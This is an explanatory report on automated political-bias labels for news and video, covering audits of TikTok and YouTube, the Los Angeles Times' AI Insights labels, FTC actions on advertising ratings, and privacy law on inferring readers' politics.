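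The published paper tests whether an unseen engagement signal, such as viewing time, could explain the gaps, but it has no similar test for labelling errors. The reported error rate of 4.3 percent allows a rough one. In the worst case, every error labelled a Democratic-aligned video as Republican-aligned. Among Republican accounts, this would add 4.3 percentage points to the share of videos from their own side and take 4.3 points from the share of opposing videos. Among Democratic accounts, it would do the reverse. Both gaps would therefore be 8.6 points too large. If every error instead labelled a neutral video as Republican-aligned, each gap would be 4.3 points too large.

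| If all errors turned | Gap in own-side videos | Gap in opposing videos |
|---|---|---|
| (as reported) | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| neutral videos into Republican-aligned ones | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Democratic-aligned videos into Republican-aligned ones | 2.9 | −1.1 |

In the worst case, labelling errors could explain the gap in opposing videos but not the gap in own-side videos. That case is very unlikely, because every error would have to go in the same direction. The models also labelled each transcript without information about which accounts had received it, so their errors could differ between the two groups only because the groups saw different videos.

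The error rate is uncertain. The accuracy and kappa for the models' first question imply that about half of the 500 transcripts were political, so the stance figures may be based on about 250. In that case, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent. The students, like the models, judged only transcripts, so their labels can't be used to detect errors caused by missing pictures or tone of voice. The researchers could have used the 500 hand labels to correct the gaps directly, as Egami and colleagues recommend, but they don't report doing so.

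Two errors could favor the reported result. First, a Democratic creator may play a clip of Trump attacking Harris in order to answer it, and the transcript may look anti-Democratic. Republican creators do the same with Democrats' words, so this would matter only if it were more common on one side. Second, the audit counts anti-Democratic videos as Republican-aligned, even when they come from the left, such as a video attacking Joe Biden over Gaza. The earlier version lists 239 anti-Democratic videos on Israel and Gaza, about 12 percent of all anti-Democratic videos, but doesn't separate left-wing from right-wing criticism.

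For the difference in attack videos to disappear, 59 percent of the videos labelled anti-Democratic in the Democratic accounts' feeds would have to be mislabelled or come from the left (14.2 would have to fall to 5.8), with no such problem on the Republican side. The validation results make that hard to believe, so the finding that Democratic accounts saw more attacks on their own party is unlikely to be the result of labelling error. It is less certain that those attacks were "Republican-aligned".

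The reason for the gaps is much less certain. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels used to train the accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, so TikTok may have treated the two sets of accounts as different kinds of viewer. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' account of the project, acknowledges that the experiment reflected some of the imbalance in the available content. In *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), co-author Yasir Zaki says the audit documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

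### The same group's YouTube audit

Three years earlier, members of the same group had found the opposite skew on another platform. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), they ran 360 automated accounts in December 2022 and January 2023. Each account watched 30 videos from one of six political classes, then 30 from the same class or another. The researchers recorded YouTube's top 20 recommendations after each video.

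Accounts that had watched Far Right videos needed to watch two Far Left ones before Far Left recommendations permanently outnumbered Far Right ones. The opposite switch took 29 videos. Recommendations for accounts trained on Right videos switched to Left after one video, while those for accounts trained on Left videos had not switched to Right after 30.

Each video took its channel's class from the merged channel lists of 2019. The researchers found that because the Left class includes late-night talk shows, accounts watching Left videos received many recommendations in YouTube's Entertainment and Comedy categories. Part of the apparent pull to the left could therefore be towards popular comedy. Using language models to label each video's transcript, as in the TikTok audit, could have separated a political monologue from an interview with an actor.

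Recommendations from channels missing from the lists had no label. For the stage in which the accounts watched their first 30 videos, the researchers analyzed only the sets of 20 recommendations in which at least half were labelled. If newer right-wing channels were missing more often than left-wing ones, the recommendations would appear further left than they were. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

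The talk shows can't explain the results for new accounts with no viewing history, because for those accounts the researchers considered only videos in YouTube's News & Politics category. Of these, 51 percent were labelled Center, 42 percent Left and 6 percent Right. About 86 percent of the videos labelled Left would have to belong in Center for Left to fall to the level of Right. However, these percentages come from only about 160 videos, probably with repeats, because the 272 accounts received 20 recommendations each and only 3 percent of those were news and politics.

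The two audits are compatible because they cover different platforms, two years apart, and measure different things. One measures the class of a channel, and the other measures support for or opposition to a party. Another audit of YouTube, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, emphasizes a different finding, that YouTube mainly recommended videos that matched the account's own politics, on both sides, without hiding opposing ones.

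### From videos to viewers

The share of videos with a given label can differ greatly from the share of people who encounter one. In the audit of congenial recommendations, channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as alt-right and conspiracy channels, never supplied more than 2.5 percent of recommendations, but over 32 percent of the simulated users encountered at least one such recommendation.

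Labelling errors also accumulate when the question is whether someone has *ever* seen a certain kind of video. The title classifier wrongly labels about 3.4 percent of other titles Far Left. If its errors are independent, a person who watches 20 videos, none of them from a far-left channel, has a 50 percent chance of appearing to have watched at least one:

1 − 0.966^20 = 0.50

After 100 videos, the chance is 97 percent. A study that used such labels to count people exposed to far-left content would mostly count people who watch many videos.

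Watch histories from real people show some sorting by party and a lot of overlap. Researchers collected the browsing histories of US survey respondents, 345 of whom watched at least one video in YouTube's News & Politics category in 2020. The median video watched by Democrats scored −0.36 and the median video watched by Republicans scored 0.53, on a scale where negative scores lean left and positive scores lean right. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 0.5 within each party, which means that many videos near the middle had viewers from both parties.

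The same histories give Democrats a score close to the center when each person counts equally. Among those who had watched at least five political videos, the typical person's median score was −0.08. The figure of −0.36 counts each video separately, so a group of Democrats with far-left viewing habits may explain the difference if they watched more videos than most.

An item's leaning is weak evidence about the person watching it. Suppose 60 percent of the political videos that Democrats watch lean left, compared with 20 percent for Republicans, and both groups watch the same number of political videos. The probability that someone watching a left-leaning video is a Democrat is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75 percent. If a classifier finds 80 percent of left-leaning videos and wrongly labels 10 percent of the others as left-leaning, the probability that someone watching a video labelled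 left-leaning is a Democrat falls to 68 percent.

People also watch and discuss the other side's videos to argue with them. Lee and colleagues cite research that found more comments from conservatives on left-leaning YouTube videos than from liberals on right-leaning ones. In the TikTok audit, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample of 500 comments on political videos. Only 63 percent of the comments on Democratic-aligned videos and 52 percent of those on Republican-aligned videos took the video's side. These figures are approximate, since the reported shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent. Many of the other comments took no side, so their writers' politics are unknown.

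Automated accounts provide no evidence about real viewers' politics, because researchers decide what the accounts watch. To find out whether users noticed a skew, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report an increase in Republican content than Democrats were to report an increase in Democratic content. This fits the audit, but respondents described their feeds from memory, and their politics may have affected which videos they remembered and which they considered partisan.

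## What happens when the labels are published or acted on

A labelling error does more damage once the label appears beside an article, is used to direct advertising money or becomes part of someone's profile. Companies and researchers publish labels anyway because they expect the labels to benefit readers and the public.

### The expected benefits

News aggregators want readers to see how the other side covers a story. AllSides co-founder John Gable describes this as "bringing power back to regular people to think for themselves" in Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025). The article also cites Pew Research Center surveys that suggest demand for such services. In 2024, 77 percent of US adults believed news organizations tend to favor one side. In 2022, 76 percent of adults thought journalists should always try to cover every side equally, but 44 percent of journalists agreed.

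Labels also let outsiders examine publishers and platforms. *A Signal Through the Noise* (2026) presents the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector as a way to identify media bias in real time, which human coders could hardly do. The TikTok audit of 2024 needed labels for 40,264 transcripts. If three people had each spent two minutes on every transcript, they would have worked about 4,000 hours in total, or two years for one full-time employee.

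Haroon and colleagues argue that without labels on this scale, nobody can systematically test whether platforms steer people towards partisan or radical content. Research on the question has produced inconsistent results, which they attribute partly to differences in how researchers measure leaning.

### Whether readers respond

A few experiments have tested whether labels change what people read. In *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (2013), Munson, Lee and Resnick gave people a browser extension that showed the political balance of their reading. Compared with a control group, users made one or two more visits a week to sites from the opposing side, or five to ten more to centrist sites. The change was modest, and the users had chosen to install the extension.

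Labels may do less to help readers notice slant within an article. Spinde describes tests of three reading aids: a warning about media bias before the article, highlighting of biased passages, and a label from a political classifier. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022), 985 participants read a biased liberal or conservative article with some combination of these aids. The warning and the highlighting made readers more aware of bias, but the political label had no measurable effect. Highlighting likely worked better than the label because it points to particular words instead of only classifying the article. None of the aids changed readers' attitudes to the subject.

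Labels can also help people avoid news from the other political side. For *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), Iyengar and Hahn showed people the same news stories with the names of different outlets attached at random. Republicans preferred stories attributed to Fox News and avoided those attributed to CNN and NPR, while Democrats avoided Fox. Readers evidently treated an outlet's name as a sign of its leaning. An explicit label would give them the same information about writers and outlets they don't know.

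Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, raises the related objection that labels make opinion pieces less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative might be won over by an argument for the rent cap, but less easily if it were labeled "left", because agreeing would then mean siding with the opposition. This is plausible, but the experiment with 985 readers neither supports nor refutes it, since attitudes didn't change with or without labels.

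### The Los Angeles Times labels

In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, the best-known case of a newspaper putting AI labels on its own articles. The feature gives each opinion piece one of five labels, from left to right, and adds a summary and opposing views. According to The Decoder, the labels come from a partnership with the startup Particle.News, and journalists do not review the AI content before publication.

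A day after launching Insights, the Los Angeles Times removed the AI tool from a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that a generated note described local accounts of the 1920s Klan as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The error was in the note, so the incident provides little evidence about the accuracy of the leaning labels.

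AllSides examined 33 of the labelled articles and rated more than a third of them further left than the newspaper's AI had. It argues that such labels make the paper look more balanced than it is, but the comparison shows only that two raters disagree. AllSides also has an interest in the result because it sells its own AI tool for checking bias. It discloses that it worked with the newspaper on article-level analysis until February 2025.

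If AllSides is right, those labels could have stayed up indefinitely, because a piece labelled "center" that should be "center-left" attracts no national attention. A publisher that relies on complaints will mostly hear about errors like a note that plays down the Klan, which attracts national attention within a day.

The Los Angeles Times kept Insights but limited it to commentary. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) reports that Times management did not answer questions about how readers were responding. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that an editor named Becerra told staff in April 2025, "Thank God there is no real bias meter". Becerra meant a graphic meter like the one AllSides displays. In July 2026 the Times was still telling readers that Insights identifies where the views in a piece may fall on the political spectrum.

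AllSides also objects that the labels cover only opinion pieces, where readers already expect a point of view, and leave out news reports, where it thinks balance matters most. But news reports contain fewer openly stated opinions, so a classifier has less evidence of their political leaning. Labeling them would increase both the benefit of correct labels and the harm of wrong ones.

### Ratings, advertisers and the US government

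Ratings can affect an outlet's income even if readers never see them. Advertising agencies buy space on thousands of websites for their clients and may use outside ratings to decide which sites to avoid. This practice led to a dispute between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets.

NewsGuard rates reliability, not political leaning, and uses journalists rather than a classifier. Columbia Journalism Review still groups it with companies that rate bias, and the FTC, in its case, treats judgments of reliability as potentially political.

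In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. On May 20, 2025, the FTC ordered the company to hand over records going back to its founding in 2018. NewsGuard supplied more than 41,000 pages before asking the agency to withdraw the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

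Meanwhile, the FTC had attached conditions to a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG. Its *Decision and Order*, issued in September 2025, bars Omnicom for ten years from using lists or ratings based on political or ideological viewpoints to direct clients' advertising in the United States. The ban covers ratings that describe news as "misinformation" or "bias" and ratings based on another organisation's journalistic standards. An advertiser can still ask for a list of sites to avoid, but Omnicom may not offer that list to anyone else.

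These terms are broad enough to cover leaning classifiers. Omnicom would break the order if it used one to drop every site labelled far right, or every site labelled far left, unless the client had asked for this. Omnicom must also report how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested because of political ideology.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, accusing it of using its powers "to attack and punish a private news organization" (NewsGuard, 2026). FIRE, the nonprofit representing NewsGuard, argues that the document demand and the merger condition violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Public Knowledge contends in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order's main purpose is to intimidate advertising agencies.

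In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of agreeing on a common standard that made sites with "misinformation" ineligible for advertising. The FTC describes this as a competition case and alleges that firms such as NewsGuard used the designation to cut off money to disfavored viewpoints. The three agencies accepted similar restrictions, which a court approved. According to the FTC, a later settlement with Havas put all of the six largest agencies under such orders.

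The FTC dropped its demand for records on April 16, 2026, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made matters worse, because more agencies could no longer use its ratings freely. A federal judge then denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction. According to a NewsGuard attorney, the judge found that the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the FTC is restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At a hearing, the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's attorney about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

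The two sides' claims could both be true. Agencies may have broken competition law by agreeing on a shared standard, and the FTC may also have singled out NewsGuard for its perceived politics. Omnicom settled without admitting to breaking the law, and the injunction ruling left the constitutional question open.

How much advertising an outlet loses from a wrong label depends on how many buyers rely on the rating, which accuracy scores don't measure. A local newspaper loses some advertising if one agency misclassifies it, but if all the large agencies use the same rating, one mistake can cost the paper most of its national advertising.

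### The American scale abroad

A classifier trained on US labels will place any English-language text on a scale between the two US parties. Haroon and colleagues drew their YouTube test from 645,187 English-language videos without checking whether the videos or channels were American. They labelled the political ones liberal, neutral or conservative on the US scale, so a political video from Australia or India would get one of the same three labels.

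A label based on US politics can be the opposite of a video's political leaning in its own country. John Howard, a conservative Australian prime minister, introduced strict national gun laws in 1996. A classifier that associates gun control with Democrats would probably give a liberal label to a speech in which Howard defended those laws. The title classifier labeled nearly all BBC News titles as left-leaning, possibly for a similar reason.

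One remedy is to collect judgments from people in the country being studied. AllSides offers to run its blind surveys in other countries, which would place the center where local readers see it. But scores from two countries would then have different zero points, so a "center" outlet in Sweden and one in Texas could disagree about most policies. Researchers have to choose between labels that fit each country and labels that are comparable across countries.

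Another remedy is to stop using a single left-right scale. AllSides editor in chief Henry Brechter told Columbia Journalism Review that the company's system is "too confined to the left/right binary". Its staff are developing a tool that uses AI to lay out as many as ten positions on an issue. On the rent cap, the tool could separate two reasons for opposing the council's plan: a free-market case against the cap and a tenant group's complaint that the cap is too weak.

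### Newsrooms that adjust to the rating

Outlets can change their coverage in response to ratings, and rating companies encourage them to. AllSides sells audits and a Bias Checker that gives journalists feedback before they publish. Its *Bias is Killing News Trust* (2025) links the growth in Newsweek's web traffic to the magazine's move to a Center rating. Traffic can grow for many other reasons, but the claim gives publishers a commercial motive to seek the same rating.

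AllSides' *Newsweek* page records the magazine's history in detail. AllSides rated it Left in May 2020 and Center by the end of that year, after editorial changes. In 2024 Newsweek requested and paid for an audit, which confirmed the Center rating. The latest results disagree:

| Review | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, March 2024 | −0.52 | Center |
| Blind survey, December 2025 | −1.53 | Lean Left |
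| Editorial review, March 2026 | −0.63 | Center |

The two most recent scores average −1.08, just inside the Lean Left range, which starts at −1. AllSides kept the Center rating with medium confidence and does not explain on its page how it weighed the survey against the review. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the same magazine Right-Center because of its editorial positions.

Some of the change in Newsweek seems real. The 2026 panel found far fewer sensational headlines and loaded words than the panel two years earlier. It still saw a slight lean to the left, mainly in how the magazine chose and framed stories about Donald Trump. Word choice is the easiest thing for a checking tool to flag and for a reporter to fix, so a magazine can remove loaded words without changing which stories it covers.

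An automatic classifier is even easier to satisfy. The simple classifier introduced with the rent report uses only two phrases, "working families" (three times) and "property rights" (once), and labels the report left. If an editor deletes two of the three uses of "working families", the scores become:

- left: 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3
- center: 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4
- right: −0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.3

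The label changes to center, although the report has the same facts, sources and sympathy for tenants. Real classifiers use far more evidence, but a newsroom that can test drafts against one can find such edits by trial and error. The classifier's accuracy on older articles would then overstate its accuracy on new ones.

The payments also create a conflict of interest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and that newsrooms receive a certificate if they pass an audit. AllSides names three news clients that improved their output, all with Center or balanced ratings. It discloses that Newsweek paid for the 2024 audit and includes the unfavorable 2025 survey on the same page, so there is no sign that it hid a bad result. But readers who see only the word "Center" on a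 chart won't learn about the payment or the survey.

### From viewing history to political opinions

Labels on articles and videos can also reveal the politics of the people who read or watch them. Even with a mediocre classifier, a person's viewing history can be strong evidence of their politics, though a single video is weak evidence.

Take the earlier example in which 60 percent of the political videos that Democrats watch lean left, compared with 20 percent for Republicans. The classifier finds 80 percent of left-leaning videos and wrongly labels 10 percent of the others left. It will therefore label 52 percent of a typical Democrat's videos left and 24 percent of a typical Republican's. If someone has watched ten videos and seven of them are labelled left, the odds that this person is a Democrat, starting from even, are:

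(0.52 / 0.24)^7 × (0.48 / 0.76)^3 = 56 to 1

That is a probability of 98 percent, compared with 68 percent after a single video labelled left. The calculation assumes that the ten videos are independent, which is rarely true. Seven of them might come from one comedian whom the viewer finds funny, or the viewer might be a Republican who watches opponents to answer them. In both cases, the program would assign a high probability to the wrong political leaning.

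The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception in Article 9 applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and research under a law that provides safeguards. A leaning label on an outlet is not personal data, but the rule applies when someone attaches that label to a named reader's browsing history.

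The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the rule broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that the protection covers sensitive facts that others can deduce indirectly, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) applied similar reasoning to online tracking. If linking a user's account to their visits to certain websites can reveal a protected characteristic, the prohibition applies even if the inference is wrong or the company did not intend to make it. The court added that visiting a website does not count as making one's opinions public.

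A company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its classifier is inaccurate. This makes sense because a wrong guess about someone's politics can harm them as much as a correct one.

In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sued Austria's postal company, offended that its algorithm had linked him to a political party. The company had used social and demographic data to estimate people's affinity for parties, for use in targeted advertising. The Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. Claimants have to show that they suffered damage, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

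The EU's Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on these protected kinds of data. Researchers who collect viewing histories may be able to use the research exception, but they need a legal basis and safeguards for inferred party labels, just as they do for survey answers.

Governments can use similar methods for surveillance. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. This means detecting a stance rather than a position on the left–right scale, but the low base rate causes the same problem. Suppose a program scans 100,000 accounts, 200 of which express the stance. It finds 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. That makes 180 correct flags and 1,996 wrong ones, so about eleven out of twelve flagged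 people had not expressed the stance. A hand-labelled sample could correct the estimated total, but it would not show which people outside the sample were wrongly flagged.

### Charges of partisanship

Critics often accuse raters of favoring one side. Vazquez (2023) reports in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets an average of 25 points higher than right-leaning ones on its 100-point scale. Vazquez works for the Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it sees as left-wing bias in the media. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized it over low scores.

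A 25-point gap could mean that the raters are harsher on the right, that the right-leaning outlets in the comparison published more errors, or both. Complaints from both sides don't show that the raters are fair, because a rater who is harsh on one side and slightly strict with the other would also receive them. A better test would have raters judge the same practices, such as a missing correction, without knowing which outlet was responsible.

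AllSides makes the same charge against AI. It cites studies that found language models lean left, and considers the Los Angeles Times labels an example. But a model's political lean does not establish which way its labels will err. AllSides says its own tools avoid the problem because people from across the political spectrum calibrate them.

AllSides has also faced questions about its own neutrality. Gable, who worked on campaigns for the Republicans Mitch McConnell and George H. W. Bush, says openly that he has a right-wing bias, and the staff tell visitors their leanings. The company argues that a mixed group with declared biases is more trustworthy than one that claims to have none. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, told Columbia Journalism Review that some of these organisations act as "a referee in a game that has very few rules".

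In the 2022 survey on Newsweek, Democrats on average thought the magazine leaned right and Republicans thought it leaned left, so its Center score came partly from opposite judgments cancelling out. In the December 2025 survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated it Lean Left. The 2025 result is more convincing because agreement across parties is much harder to explain by the raters' own politics.

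### What to disclose with a label

The ways in which these labels go wrong suggest what a publisher should tell readers. For an automatic label on the rent report, a notice could read as follows (the test results are invented):

> A program rated this article left (50%), narrowly ahead of center (48%). It learned from ratings of whole outlets, not single articles. We tested it on 600 recent articles from outlets that were not in its training data. Human readers agreed with 58% of its left labels, 71% of its center labels and 49% of its right labels, give or take 8 points. You can dispute this label by writing to the standards editor, who will reply within five days.

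The source of the labels comes near the top because it determines what the program learned to predict. The split between training and test articles is just as important, because a classifier that does well on familiar outlets may do badly on new ones. Results for each label are more useful to readers than overall accuracy, because someone who sees a label wants to know how often that label is right. These results should come from articles with roughly the same mix of classes as the publisher's own.

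The probabilities of the chosen label and the runner-up show when the program nearly chose another label, but only if the publisher has checked that they are calibrated. A publisher that combines labels into a claim about an outlet or platform should also report a margin of error and a correction based on hand-labelled items. Any payments from rated outlets should be disclosed beside the rating.

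AllSides' page on Newsweek gives dates, scores, a confidence level and conflicting results, and it mentions a paid audit. The Los Angeles Times tells readers that AI produces the analysis in its Insights feature and invites feedback, but its description of the feature includes no error rates or procedure for changing a label.

A feedback form counts as an appeal only if someone has the authority to change the label and must give a reason for keeping it. An outlet should be able to challenge the evidence as well as the label, including which articles the rater used. Whoever publishes the labels should also date each one and keep a public record of changes, so that advertisers and researchers who copied an old label can find out that it has been corrected.
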